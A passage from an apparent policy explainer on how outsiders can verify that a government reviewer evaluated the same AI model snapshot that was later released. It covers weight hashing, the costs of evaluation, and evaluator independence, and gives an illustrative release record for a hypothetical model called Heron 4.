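Security is a stronger objection, because every extra copy of a model's weights is another copy that could be stolen. The reviewer can avoid taking a copy by calculating the hashes on the developer's premises with its own program, but it then has to trust that the developer's machine runs the program as written.

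These checks vary widely in the time, computing and money they need. At one gigabyte per second, hashing two terabytes of files takes about 33 minutes. Attestation slows every server a little, and an embedded team needs salaries and months of staff time. Who pays also affects how much outsiders can trust the result. Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Accenture, a consultancy it already runs a joint business group with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

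### The smallest useful release record

A developer could publish a record like this on launch day, without disclosing any test results:

| Field | Entry for Heron 4 |
|---|---|
| Identifier and channels | heron-4, on Calder's own interface and one cloud platform |
| Reviewer | The name of the government body |
| Reviewer's first access | November 1, 14:00 UTC |
| Snapshot reviewed | The commitment *c*, with *r* and *m* |
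| Safeguards during the review | Safety classifiers off |
| First access by any other outside party | December 1, 09:00 UTC |
| General availability | December 10, 17:00 UTC, on both channels |
| Snapshot released | The same files, which the reviewer checked on December 10 |
| Safeguards at release | Safety classifiers on, version 2 |
| Signatures | Calder for every entry; the reviewer for its access, the safeguards it tested and the comparison of files |

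If Calder sends the reviewer more than one snapshot, each needs its own commitment and access date. If Calder changes the model or its safeguards after launch, it should add a dated entry and keep the old one.

This record lets a checker see that the government had the released snapshot for just under 30 days before any partner got it, which fits the period in Executive Order 14409. The checker can test the general-availability date with an ordinary account and ask the reviewer to confirm its signature. Only Calder vouches for when partners first got access, but partners can contradict it. For example, if a partner published outputs from Heron 4 on October 28, the record Calder signed would be false.
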